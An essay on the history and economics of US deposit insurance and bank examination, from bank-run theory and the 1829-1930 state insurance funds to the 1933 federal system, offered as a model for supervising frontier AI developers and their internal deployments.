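# Deposit insurance in exchange for bank examination as a model for AI oversight

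## Why governments insure bank deposits and inspect banks

Deposit insurance guarantees that depositors will get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. In the United States, it comes with inspection. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, and American banks can also borrow from the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. They let government examiners read loan files, risk reports and other records that the public never sees.

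Some people now propose similar inspections for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, the developer he heads, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Inspection appeals partly because it can begin before a developer releases anything, when its riskiest work may happen. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say they promptly told the US government. Officials who waited for a product launch before asking questions would have had to rely on the companies to tell them.

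Whether banking is a good model for AI oversight depends on why governments insure deposits and inspect banks. They do both because of how banks get their money.

### Why depositors run

Banks use deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, to fund mortgages and business loans that take years to repay. A bank that has to sell those loans at short notice will get less than they are worth.

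*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) illustrates the arrangement with a small example. A hundred people have 1 each to invest. The only investment available returns 2 after two periods, or just the original 1 if cashed in after one. Twenty-five people will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which. A bank can pool the money and offer 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits. Paying 25 people 1.28 each uses up 32 of the bank's 100. The remaining 68 doubles to 136, which gives the other 75 people 1.813 each. The average payout is a little lower than people would get by investing alone (1.68 against 1.75), but a cautious saver will take the deal because it pays more when the saver badly needs cash.

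The weak point is the 1.28. If all hundred depositors ask for it on the same day, the bank owes 128 and can raise only 100. So each depositor has to guess what the others will do. When a fraction f of them withdraws early, each of those who wait gets

2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f).

Depositors who wait receive the promised 1.813 each if a quarter of depositors withdraw early, 1.44 if half do, and 1.16 if 60 percent do. Once more than 56.25 percent withdraw early, those who wait get less than the 1.28 paid for withdrawing early, and after 79 people have asked for their money, nothing is left for anyone else. A depositor who expects that many others will withdraw should therefore withdraw too, and if all depositors expect this and act on it, their expectation comes true.

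In the example, this bank's investments carry no risk. Diamond points out that a false newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, since they might still expect others to act on it. It even makes sense for a bank to have a large lobby, because a queue that reaches the street looks like a run to people walking past.

### Insurance and lending as two remedies

The oldest defence against a run is for the bank to stop paying. If it stops after 25 withdrawals, the other 75 depositors know that their 1.813 is safe and have no reason to hurry. This works perfectly only when the bank knows how many people really need cash. If 35 need it one year and 20 the next, a fixed cut-off will sometimes refuse cash to people with rent to pay.

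Deposit insurance avoids that. The government promises 1.28 to everyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to everyone who waits, whatever the others do. Waiting now always pays more, so only those who need the money early withdraw early. In this simple setting, the guarantee costs nothing because nobody has to use it. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), who introduced the model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, argue that governments have an advantage over private insurers because a government can tax, while a private insurer must hold enough reserves to make its promise believable.

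A central bank can achieve much the same result by lending. Suppose 60 depositors ask for a total of 76.8. The bank cashes in 32 of its investments, as planned, and borrows the other 44.8 from the central bank, using the remaining 68 as collateral. Those 68 grow to 136. After repaying the loan (interest-free, for simplicity), the bank has 91.2 for its 40 patient depositors, which is more than it owes them, so nobody gained by running. The Federal Reserve makes such loans through a standing facility called the discount window.

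Deposit insurance and central bank lending are equivalent remedies for runs if loans never go bad, as Diamond and Dybvig note. If loans can go bad, the two are no longer equivalent. A central bank that must always lend gives banks a reason to take more risk, and one that may refuse leaves depositors unsure whether it will lend, which can itself set off a run. Walter Bagehot gave the classic advice in 1873, which is to lend freely to solvent banks (those whose assets cover their debts), against collateral, at high rates. A central bank can hardly follow this advice without some way of telling which banks are solvent, which is one reason to inspect their books.

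### How often runs destroy sound banks

The Diamond and Dybvig model shows that a run can cause a healthy bank to fail, but not how often this happens. The evidence indicates that it is uncommon. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) distinguishes the loan value a bank needs to be solvent from the higher value it needs to be safe from panic. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and owes depositors 92. If its loans will eventually bring in less than 82, the bank is insolvent, and a run only makes it fail sooner. If closing the bank in a hurry would destroy a fifth of the loans' value, the bank is safe from panic only if the loans would otherwise bring in at least 102.5, because four fifths of 102.5 is 82. Between 82 and 102.5, the bank's survival depends on whether depositors expect one another to withdraw.

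Few failures seem to come from that middle band. The same three economists used newspapers to collect more than 3,000 American bank runs from 1863 to 1934. Their summary, *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), puts the chance that a bank failed after a run at 38 percent. For the weakest tenth of banks, judged by capital, profits and funding, it was 63 percent. The strongest tenth also suffered runs but essentially never failed because of them. They borrowed from other banks, raised new money from their owners, or had cash delivered in view of depositors. Creditors of the banks that failed recovered about 75 percent of what they had lent, according to Correia and colleagues, which suggests that most of these banks were already insolvent, unless the closing itself destroyed a great deal of value. At the height of the Great Depression,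 more banks failed than their balance sheets would have predicted, so contagion may have mattered more then.

This changes the case for insurance but does not remove it. If runs mostly closed banks that were already insolvent, they had a harsh but useful effect that insurance prevents. Correia and colleagues cite evidence that insured deposits now tend to flow into failing banks and replace the uninsured money that is leaving. In the modern American system, a failing bank usually closes when a supervisor decides to close it. A supervisor may also let a weak or insolvent bank stay open, a choice known as forbearance, without a run to force its closure.

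### What the insurer has to worry about

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a bank might have 100 in assets and owe its depositors 92. It can make safe loans that return 104, or take a gamble that returns 130 or 60 with equal odds.

| | Safe loans | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
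| Value of the bank's assets | 104 | 130 | 60 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Owners receive | 12 | 38 | 0 | 19 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 32 | 16 |

The gamble is a bad investment because it lowers the expected payoff from 104 to 95. But the owners can lose no more than their stake, so they expect 19 from the gamble and only 12 from the safe loans. The insurer expects to lose 16 if the bank gambles. The depositors get 92 whatever happens, so they have no reason to object, or even to find out which the bank has chosen.

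Without insurance, depositors would have to care whether the bank gambled. They would get back 92 if the gamble succeeded and 60 if it failed, so to expect 92 on average they would need the bank to promise them 124. The owners would then keep 6 if the gamble succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of 3, so they would make the safe loans instead. Insurance prevents runs but also removes this check. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* notes that the bank knows a risky investment will not spark a run. There is some evidence of this effect in practice. When Denmark temporarily made its deposit insurance unlimited during the 2008 financial crisis, deposits moved disproportionately to weaker banks with riskier loans, according to research that Correia and colleagues review.

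The insurer can try to restore the check by requiring capital, meaning that the owners fund more of the bank themselves. If this bank owed depositors 70 instead of 92, its owners would expect 34 from the safe loans and 30 from the gamble, and would choose the loans. They would prefer the loans whenever the bank owed less than 78, and less capital would be enough to deter a less extreme gamble. The insurer can instead charge a premium that depends on risk. If the bank still owed 92 and the insurer charged 16 in advance for the gamble and nothing for the safe loans, owners who gambled would expect 3.

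Both the premium and the capital requirement depend on knowing what the bank has done with the money. A premium of 16 won't deter a bank that can describe the gamble as a safe loan, and a capital requirement means little if the bank values bad loans at their full price. Supervisors therefore conduct examinations, which are direct reviews of a firm's records, systems and staff, often on its premises. Examination matters most when a bank is already in trouble. If the safe loans would return only 92, the owners would get nothing from making them and would still expect 19 from the gamble. Diamond and Dybvig left risky loans out of their model, but they expected that insurance would still be worth having with those loans included, and that some sort of bank regulation would accompany it. They compared such regulation to the conditions that bondholders write into a loan.

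### Regulation, supervision and audit

People often use "regulation", "audit" and "supervision" interchangeably, but proposals for AI oversight depend on the differences between them. Regulation, in the narrow sense, sets general rules for every firm of a certain kind, such as a minimum level of capital. An audit checks a firm's accounts or practices, usually at set intervals and against a fixed standard. Supervision is continuing oversight of a particular firm by officials who can demand non-public information and use their judgment about what to do with it.

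A bank might satisfy the capital rule and pass its audit while lending most of its money to property developers in one city. A supervisor can ask about those loans and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, tell the bank to change course. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* identifies information-gathering and discretionary authority as the two elements of supervision, and traces both to the oversight of banks. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level and look at new products before they reach the market. They may raise a concern informally first and move on to formal orders if that fails. Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts more weight on sustained attention, arguing that someone who follows a single company continuously will understand it in a way that a visiting inspector with a standard form will not.

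Wills acknowledges that giving supervisors discretion carries risks. They can treat firms arbitrarily or leave them unsure how to comply. They can start to serve the interests of the industry they oversee (regulatory capture), particularly when it pays far better than government does. The secrets they collect also make them a target for hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the dangers of official discretion, and where supervision could work. Bank supervision arguably meets these conditions, because it is hard to write a rule in advance that separates safe loans from gambles for every borrower. Wills thinks supervision of frontier AI developers meets them too.

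### Frontier developers and internal deployment

Who counts as a frontier developer depends partly on how the law is written. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

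Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, including before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when a system is not yet doing any work, and give several reasons why it can be riskier than a public launch. Companies often use internal versions that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. An internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. If it helps design the next model, its mistakes may carry over into later public products.

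Outsiders see very little of this because they don't have the user complaints, press coverage and independent research that follow a model's release. They learn only what the company chooses to disclose. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* said that governance of the practice appeared to be absent. California has since partly filled the gap. Its law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes purely internal use. But separate clauses require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries come without the underlying test data and that the law provides no independent way to check them.

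## State deposit insurance funds from 1829 to 1930

Fourteen American states insured bank customers before the federal government did. Six began between 1829 and 1858, and eight between 1907 and 1917. All inspected banks in some way, but some did so far better than others, so their history is a rough test of whether insurance needs inspection to work.

### New York's Safety Fund

The early schemes mainly concerned paper money. Before the Civil War, about half the money that banks supplied was notes that individual banks issued and promised to redeem. When a bank failed, people who had never chosen to deal with it might be holding its notes. New York began insuring both notes and deposits in 1829. According to a history by the federal deposit insurer, the FDIC (2024), the Syracuse businessman who devised the plan, Joshua Forman, borrowed the idea from Canton, where merchants licensed to trade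 with foreigners were liable for one another's debts. Each New York bank paid half a percent of its capital into a common fund every year until it had contributed 3 percent.

The same law created three bank commissioners. *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States* (Golembe and Warburton, 1958) traces modern American bank examination to them. Earlier inspectors usually visited a bank only when something seemed wrong, and did little more than check the figures it had already reported. The commissioners had to visit every insured bank at least once every four months. They could read all of a bank's books and question its staff under oath, and an anonymous pamphleteer called them "spies and inquisitors".

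Insurance and examination each helped make the other acceptable to banks. Sound banks did not want to pay for reckless ones, and regular examination addressed that complaint. Banks also disliked opening their books, but they had less reason to object once they were all paying for one another's failures.

The arrangement worked well at first. Five insured banks got into serious trouble in the panic of 1837, and money from the fund restored four of them to solvency. But another eleven banks failed between 1840 and 1842, and some had been badly run for years. Three Buffalo banks had issued about $425,000 more in notes than the law allowed. The managers of a bank in Oswego had been using its money for their own speculations since it opened in 1836.

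Golembe and Warburton suspect that the commissioners missed this, or at least did not report it, because they were inexperienced. They also point to the workload, which rose from about 30 examinations per commissioner in the first year to about 100 a year by 1839. The commissioners also had little power to act on what they found. According to the magazine Financial History (2025), they could advise banks but not compel them. They could ask a court to close a bank that was insolvent or had broken the law, but not a solvent bank that was making terrible loans legally.

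The failures emptied the fund. The legislature let it borrow, but some creditors waited until 1851 for their money, and others probably sold their claims at a discount. Legislators also stopped insuring deposits, and in 1843 they abolished the commissioners. From then on, the state could examine a bank only if officials suspected it was unsound or had filed a false report. One superintendent of banking complained that insolvent banks never revealed their insolvency in their reports. Golembe and Warburton found only ten examinations between 1845 and 1854, and five of those banks closed soon after.

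Of the 21 cases of serious trouble in New York's fund, 16 arose before the state gave up regular visits by its bank commissioners. The periods before and after are not fairly comparable, because the first included a deep depression and the number of insured banks later dwindled. Still, frequent visits by overworked officials with weak powers did not keep the fund solvent.

### Banks that were liable for one another

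Indiana's insurance system, created in 1834, had no fund. If a bank failed and its assets did not cover its debts within a year, the other member banks had to make up the difference.

Mutual liability gave banks a much stronger reason to care whether other banks failed. A New York bank with $200,000 of capital paid at most $1,000 a year, however many other banks failed. If one of 13 banks in a mutual system failed and left a shortfall of $120,000, and the other 12 shared it equally, each would owe $10,000.

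Each of the Indiana banks appointed one member of the supervisory board, and the legislature appointed the rest. The banks had reason to want strict supervision, because lenient supervision would have cost them money. The board could close a bank for insolvency, mismanagement or disobeying an order, and the bank could not appeal to the courts. It examined every bank at least twice a year, without warning. A list of questions from 1840 covered directors who did not repay their loans, and loans made in one person's name for another's benefit. When directors and the cashier (the chief officer) of the Lafayette bank borrowed too heavily from it, the board threatened to suspend the bank, and the cashier resigned. In 1843 the board closed the Lawrenceburgh bank, which had been favouring its own directors and shareholders, and reopened it a few months later with no known loss to anyone.

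Vermont and Michigan copied New York's insurance system. No insured Indiana bank failed in about thirty years. Ohio and Iowa later combined mutual liability with a fund that banks paid into before they opened.

| State | Period | Who covered losses | Regular examinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1829–1866 | Fund | Three a year until 1843 | Paid all claims presented, some very late |
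| Vermont | 1831–1866 | Fund | One a year | Creditors recovered only part of their money |
| Indiana | 1834–1865 | Other banks | Two a year | No failures |
| Michigan | 1836–1842 | Fund | Three a year until 1840 | Fund paid creditors nothing |
| Ohio | 1845–1866 | Other banks, then fund | One a year | Four failures, insured noteholders paid in full |
| Iowa | 1858–1865 | Other banks, then fund | Two a year | No failures |

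Michigan's scheme began a year before the panic of 1837 and soon collapsed. All but one of its banks closed within three years. They had paid in only about $3,000, all of which was spent on administration, while claims exceeded $1 million. Golembe and Warburton calculate that to cover the costs, the banks would have had to pay an annual premium of about 39 percent of everything they owed.

Supervisors in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa had more power to act on what they learned from examinations, and the banks that would pay for a failure wanted them to use that power. The number of examinations does not explain the states' different results, since Michigan's law called for three a year and Ohio managed with one.

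Ohio and Iowa were also lucky in their timing. Ohio started its system during a recovery and Iowa just after the panic of 1857, so both had time to build up money before any serious test. Indiana, by contrast, went through the panic of 1837 and the long depression that followed without a fund, and Golembe and Warburton find it hard to attribute its record to anything but good supervision.

Supervision alone may not deserve all the credit, since it came with mutual liability and a small membership of no more than 20 banks. Until 1852 the members were also the only banks in Indiana, so their owners had a valuable privilege to protect. But limited competition can't be the whole explanation. The state later let other banks open without joining the scheme, and 68 of them suspended operations between 1855 and 1862, while the insured banks still had no failures.

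### The New York Clearing House

Banks could also supervise one another without a law. In 1853, New York City banks founded the Clearing House to settle checks drawn on one another in one place each day. Members agreed to report their condition and to let a committee examine their books. The committee could suspend or expel a bank, which would then lose its place in the daily settlement. During panics, the Clearing House issued loan certificates, which members could use in place of cash to settle with one another. Members shared any losses on these loans, so they had good reason to check whether a borrowing bank was sound.

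The New York Clearing House offered a private version of this bargain, lending to members that submitted to inspection. In October 1907, depositors began withdrawing money from the Mercantile National Bank after its president, F. Augustus Heinze, was involved in a failed copper speculation. The Clearing House examined the bank and agreed to support it, but only after Heinze and the other directors resigned. The arrangement did little for nonmembers. One of them, the Knickerbocker Trust Company, suspended payments a few days later, and the panic spread.

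*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), which proposes outside checks on AI companies, says that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks and became law only later. In New York the law came first, 24 years before banks founded the Clearing House.

### The eight funds of 1907 to 1917

By the 1860s the federal government guaranteed the notes of federally chartered national banks, and it soon taxed state banks' notes out of existence. The early schemes ended as member banks took national charters or their state charters expired. By 1900, Americans held about seven times as much money in deposits as in national bank notes, and deposits had no federal guarantee.

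After the panic of 1907, eight states set up funds to insure bank deposits. Oklahoma was first, followed by Kansas, Nebraska, Texas, Mississippi, South Dakota, North Dakota and Washington. Average annual premiums ranged from about an eighth of a percent of deposits in Kansas to two thirds of a percent in Texas. No state promised to pay depositors itself if its fund ran out.

Most of the states eventually made membership compulsory for state-chartered banks. Kansas and Washington left it voluntary, and Texas let banks post a bond instead. The US Attorney General ruled in 1908 that national banks could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed in the same towns. Gatch's *Selling Solidity* describes how state banks advertised the guarantee on their checks.

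Formal supervision was stronger than it had been in New York. Examiners usually visited twice a year, and officials could order banks to correct violations. In four states, they could also remove bank officers. But according to the FDIC history, there were too few examiners with too little money, and officials met resistance when they tried to enforce the law. Supervision was worst in Oklahoma, where banks entered the scheme after what Westerfield's *Unfavorable Conditions In Oklahoma* calls a very superficial examination, and where the bank commissioner's office became corrupt after 1919.

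### Where the deposits went

*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses the competition between insured and uninsured banks to measure the effects of deposit insurance. It compares insured banks with national banks in the same states, which were outside the scheme, and with state banks in neighbouring states that had no insurance. A simple before-and-after comparison could have been misleading, because the states that adopted insurance may have been growing quickly anyway. The data cover 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks every other year from 1900 to 1920. The insured banks in this part of the study were in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota.

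They measured changes in deposits against those of national banks in states without insurance. By that measure, national banks in the insured states lost 13.8 percent of their deposits and uninsured state banks nearby lost 1.4 percent, while insured banks gained 15.6 percent. To isolate the effect of being insured, Calomiris and Jaremski removed the part of the change that was common to all banks in the insured states and the part that was common to state banks across the region:

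15.6 − (−13.8) − (−1.4) = 30.8 percent.

The same method gives a 24.9 percent increase in lending from insurance. Insurance also made banks less safe. Their cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets, and their capital fell by 2.6 points.

Depositors at insured banks seem to have stopped checking whether their bank was sound. At uninsured state banks, deposits grew faster when a bank had more capital, and more slowly when it had lent out more of its money or held more foreclosed property. At insured banks these relationships almost disappeared, which fits the theory of moral hazard.

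The timing supports this reading. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect, and had to pass new ones before their funds began operating in 1911 and 1916, respectively. State bank deposits jumped relative to those of national banks only once the funds were running. If a local boom had caused both the laws and the growth, deposits should have risen earlier.

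An earlier study by Felipe Aldunate also found that insured banks attracted more deposits, but it found no effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that his study compared only three pairs of states, and only a year before and a year after insurance began.

### Farm prices, small banks and weak inspection

Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, then fell sharply after 1920. Washington's fund stopped operating in 1921, and the other seven had done the same by early 1930. Texas's fund paid every claim but became insolvent after most of its members withdrew. In the other states, as much as 70 percent of the insured deposits in failed banks were never repaid from any source. Larger banks often avoided the funds' rising charges by switching to national charters, which left weaker banks to support the funds.

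The price collapse explains part of this. Farm states without insurance also had many failures, and Clark Warburton, in a later study that Calomiris and Jaremski quote, called falling prices the major factor in Oklahoma, with lax supervision making matters worse. But insured banks had also bet more heavily on the boom. The effect of insurance on deposits was concentrated in counties whose crops had risen most in value. Excluding the war years reduces the estimated effect from 31 percent to about 20 percent. After the crash, deposits at uninsured state banks had largely stabilised by 1924, while those at insured banks kept falling.

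The small size of the banks also helps to explain why the funds failed. Most banks had a single office and lent to farmers who depended on one or two crops. A fund whose members all lend against wheat in the same state will face most of its claims at once, however honest its examiners are. Size can't easily explain the difference between insured and uninsured banks, since the neighbouring states had similar banks, and the results barely changed when Calomiris and Jaremski looked only at counties along the state borders.

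The evidence on inspection is weaker than the evidence on insurance. Calomiris and Jaremski studied insurance under generally poor supervision and did not measure how well each state examined its banks, so their results can't show that better supervision would have prevented the effects they found. They cite Ching-Yi Chung and Gary Richardson, who found an unusually large rise in suspensions caused by mismanagement in the insured states before the collapse. Good examiners might have caught some of those cases. But incentives mattered apart from inspection. In Kansas, where sound banks could stay out of the insurance fund and avoid subsidising weak ones, insurance affected lending and cash reserves less than in Nebraska or South Dakota.

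Examiners in 1918 would also have found it hard to criticise loans against farmland, because farmers were prosperous and their land was worth more every year. To stop such loans, a supervisor would have needed to doubt the boom and have the authority to act. Indiana's board had both the doubt and the authority in May 1836, a year before the panic, when it told its banks to prepare to cut their lending to no more than twice their capital.

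## The federal bargain of 1933 and its terms

When the last state fund stopped operating in early 1930, bank failures still seemed to be a rural problem. More than 600 banks a year had failed since 1921, but most were small farm-area banks, and many people thought the banking system was stronger without them. Then a wave of failures at the end of 1930 led depositors across the country to withdraw cash. The figures below come from the FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998).

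| Year | Banks that suspended operations | Depositors' losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1929 (yearly average) | 635 | $63 million |
| 1930 | 1,350 | $237 million |
| 1931 | 2,293 | $390 million |
| 1932 | 1,453 | $168 million |
| 1933 | 4,000 | $540 million |

The Federal Reserve did little to help. Its officials generally blamed failures on bad management, and they felt no responsibility for most of the banks that failed in 1930 because those banks were not members of the Federal Reserve System. In 1932 the federal government set up a new lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), which authorised almost $900 million in loans to more than 4,000 banks by the end of the year. But Congress ordered the RFC to publish the names of its borrowers, starting in August. Depositors saw a listed bank as weak and often withdrew their money, so many banks stopped asking for help.

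### The bank holiday

By 4 March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, every state had declared a bank holiday. Roosevelt closed all the country's banks two days later, and officials then decided which ones could reopen. The Treasury licensed Federal Reserve members on the advice of the regional Federal Reserve Banks and the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters and supervises national banks. State authorities licensed the others. About 4,000 of the banks that closed in early 1933 never reopened.

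Officials could make these decisions within days because examiners already had files on the banks. Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025) that closing the weak banks made the government's implied guarantee of the others credible. Roosevelt's predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had ordered supervisors to keep banks open as a show of strength, but depositors kept leaving, Vanatta said at the launch of the pair's book on the subject, transcribed in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025). After Roosevelt's bank holiday, they brought their money back. Emergency legislation also helped by letting the Federal Reserve lend newly printed currency to its member banks against little collateral. Examination had thus helped the government calm a panic nine months before it insured any deposits.

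### How insurance became law

Roosevelt did not want deposit insurance. When his future vice president, John Nance Garner, asked him to support it, Roosevelt replied that it would never work. *More Lives than a Cat* (Gates, 2017) calls it a misperception that the insurance was part of Roosevelt's New Deal. Members of Congress had introduced 150 bills to protect depositors since 1886.

Henry Steagall of Alabama, who chaired the House banking committee, was the main champion of deposit insurance in 1933. His counterpart in the Senate, Carter Glass of Virginia, wanted to reform banking but opposed insurance, citing the failure of state insurance funds. Other critics said insurance would remove the penalty for bad management. The president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous".

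Glass dropped his opposition to deposit insurance because voters wanted it and would not accept a banking bill without it. Insurance also appealed to people who wanted to preserve the country's thousands of small, independent banks. The main alternative was to let large banks open branches more widely, which would have spread their risks across many places but threatened the small banks. The final law established deposit insurance and also loosened the limits on branches for national banks.

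The administration asked for a year's delay before insurance began. Senator Arthur Vandenberg instead proposed a temporary fund that would start on 1 January 1934. Vice President Garner, who was presiding over the Senate's impeachment trial of a judge, suspended the trial so that Vandenberg could introduce the amendment, and the Senate adopted it overwhelmingly. The House negotiators disliked the amendment and accepted it only when the senators threatened to drop insurance altogether. The American Bankers Association urged its members to telegraph Roosevelt and ask for a veto, but he signed the Banking Act on 16 June 1933.

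### The entry examinations

The new Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had to examine every state bank outside the Federal Reserve System that applied for insurance. It received 7,834 applications and had about three months to complete the examinations. It borrowed examiners from the Comptroller of the Currency and the states and recruited experienced bankers. By December it had nearly 1,700 examiners, or one for every four or five applicants.

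The FDIC approved 83 percent of the applicants by the end of the year and rejected 977 banks, almost all because they owed more than their assets were worth. According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Supervision*, the test was lenient. A bank passed if its assets at least equalled its debts, and a tenth of the banks that passed had no capital. A stricter test might have started runs on the banks that failed it. All but 140 of the rejected banks soon qualified after raising money locally, obtaining guarantees from their directors or selling stakes to the RFC.

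Federal Reserve members needed only a certificate from the Treasury, because federal agencies already examined them. But as the deadline approached, as many as 2,000 banks turned out not to deserve one. Jesse Jones, who ran the RFC, feared the news would destroy public confidence. He persuaded Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau to certify them anyway, and promised the RFC would make them sound within six months.

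Federal deposit insurance began with large-scale forbearance. The forbearance worked because the government also had money to recapitalize the banks. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) put $1.35 billion of capital into banks in late 1933 and early 1934. The FDIC re-examined state banks whose capital was below 10 percent of deposits, and the share of its newly admitted banks below that level fell from 35 percent to 13 percent during 1934. Examiners identified the shortfalls, but the RFC supplied most of the money that offset the banks' losses on bad assets.

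The fund opened with 13,201 insured banks, including 90 percent of all commercial banks. Nine of them failed in 1934, after more than 9,000 bank suspensions in the previous four years. Fifty-two licensed banks without insurance also failed in 1934, a far higher rate, but the uninsured group included banks that the FDIC had rejected as insolvent. The FDIC attributed much of the low number of failures to the RFC's money, the economic recovery and the closing of so many weak banks in 1933.

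### Who joined, who examined and who could borrow

The terms depended on what kind of bank it was.

| Type of bank | Deposit insurance | Main federal examiner | Discount window |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | Compulsory | Comptroller of the Currency | Yes |
| State bank in the Federal Reserve System | Compulsory | Federal Reserve | Yes |
| Other state bank | By application | FDIC | From 1980 |

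In the Banking Act of 1933, the U.S. Congress told the Comptroller of the Currency to close any national bank that had not joined the permanent insurance plan by July 1934. A state bank that belonged to the Federal Reserve System would lose its membership if it did not join the plan. Other state banks could stay out, but the law originally required those that wanted to keep their insurance to join the Federal Reserve System within two years. Congress postponed that requirement, narrowed it and dropped it in 1939.

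Insurance and central bank lending therefore remained separate. A state bank outside the Federal Reserve System could have insured deposits but ordinarily could not use the discount window. The Federal Reserve had its own reason to examine banks' books, since it accepted their loans as collateral. Conti-Brown and Vanatta write that in the 1920s the regional Federal Reserve Banks demanded files on individual borrowers, and that the Atlanta and San Francisco banks designed special forms for citrus growers. The 1933 Act also let the Federal Reserve Board cut off a bank's borrowing if the bank ignored an order to stop increasing its loans against stocks and bonds. In 1980 Congress opened the discount window to other depository institutions, including savings banks and credit unions, and required them to hold reserves against some of their deposits.

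### Who paid

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks provided the FDIC's first $289 million. The 1933 Act's long-term plan resembled the mutual liability of Indiana's banks. Whenever the insurer's net losses reached a quarter of 1 percent of the insured banks' deposits, each bank would have to contribute another quarter of 1 percent of its own deposits, and could pay no dividends until it did. Large depositors would have shared the losses too, which would have given them some reason to ask how their bank was run. The plan covered the first $10,000 of a deposit in full, 75 percent of the next $40,000 and half of anything above that. A depositor with $60,000 in a failed bank would have received $45,000 from the insurer.

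This plan never took effect. Banks objected to charges that had no upper limit, and Congress replaced the plan in the *Banking Act of 1935*. The new law insured each depositor up to $5,000 and charged every bank one twelfth of 1 percent of its total deposits a year. A bank with $1 million in deposits paid $833, whether it bought government bonds or lent everything to one property developer. Large banks complained that they would pay for many deposits too large to be fully insured.

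The FDIC had recommended the premium of one twelfth of 1 percent. It calculated that covering depositors' losses from 1865 to 1934 would have required about a third of 1 percent, four times as much, but it left out the worst years on the grounds that recent reforms had made bank failures less likely. In case that was wrong, the law directed the Treasury and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to buy up to $500 million of the FDIC's debt if the FDIC needed money to pay depositors.

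These changes made examination more important. The premium was fixed regardless of risk (Congress did not require risk-based premiums until 1991), so banks had less reason than Indiana's had to want strict supervision of one another.

### Was it really a bargain?

Bank examination was older than deposit insurance. In 1863 Congress created the Comptroller's office to supervise national banks, seventy years before it insured their deposits. Section 21 of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, reprinted in *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, required at least two examinations of every member bank each year. By 1914 every state regularly examined its own banks. When insurance began, national banks gained protection for their depositors without having to accept a new examiner.

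Banks that the government examined before 1933 also received benefits. National banks received a federal charter and could issue notes that the Treasury guaranteed. The guarantee made the notes acceptable everywhere, and it exposed the Treasury to little risk because banks had to back their notes with government bonds. Members of the Federal Reserve System could borrow from it. This history shows that the government can require examination as a condition of doing business before it has something like deposit insurance to offer, though it does not show that businesses will accept examination in exchange for nothing.

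The bargain was clearest for state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, which could accept federal examination in exchange for deposit insurance or remain uninsured. About 85 percent had applied for insurance by the end of 1933. According to the FDIC timeline *The 1930's*, about 6,800 of them came under the FDIC's supervision, and federal oversight extended to all commercial banks for the first time.

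Mutual savings banks, which belonged to their depositors, could also choose insurance, but most declined it. Only 36 percent had insurance when the fund opened, and 169 of the 214 that had joined left in June 1934. Some thought the premium was too high for such safe institutions, and others doubted that state law allowed them to take part. They also had less to fear from runs, because they could legally restrict withdrawals. AI developers have no depositors, so they would have even less use for protection from runs.

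For national banks, the change was more in the purpose and consequences of examination. Before 1933, Conti-Brown and Vanatta argue, supervisors could do little about a badly run bank except scold it or close it. They often hesitated to close one because of the political consequences. The 1935 Act allowed the FDIC to end the insurance of a bank that continued unsafe practices after a warning. The FDIC now stood to lose money if supervisors missed a problem, and from 1936 it reviewed the examination reports that the Comptroller and the Federal Reserve wrote on the banks they supervised.

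The new laws also gave bankers benefits that some may have valued as much as insurance. Congress ended double liability, a rule that could make shareholders of a failed national bank pay an additional amount, up to the face value of their shares. It banned interest on checking accounts and authorised limits on savings rates, so banks could no longer outbid one another freely for deposits. Before insuring a new bank, the FDIC had to consider whether the local community needed one. The FDIC later concluded that most bankers in the 1950s were content to accept tight regulation in exchange for its restraints on competition.

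Congress adopted the parts of this arrangement at different times, and although they came to depend on one another, banks and the government never negotiated them as a single deal. Natalucci (2025), reviewing Conti-Brown and Vanatta's book, describes a system that grew by "incremental adaptation" as each crisis added another layer. Conti-Brown and Vanatta call supervision a kind of bargain, but they mean a continuing negotiation over who manages financial risk. That seems right. Many of the bankers who later defended the arrangement had tried to stop it.

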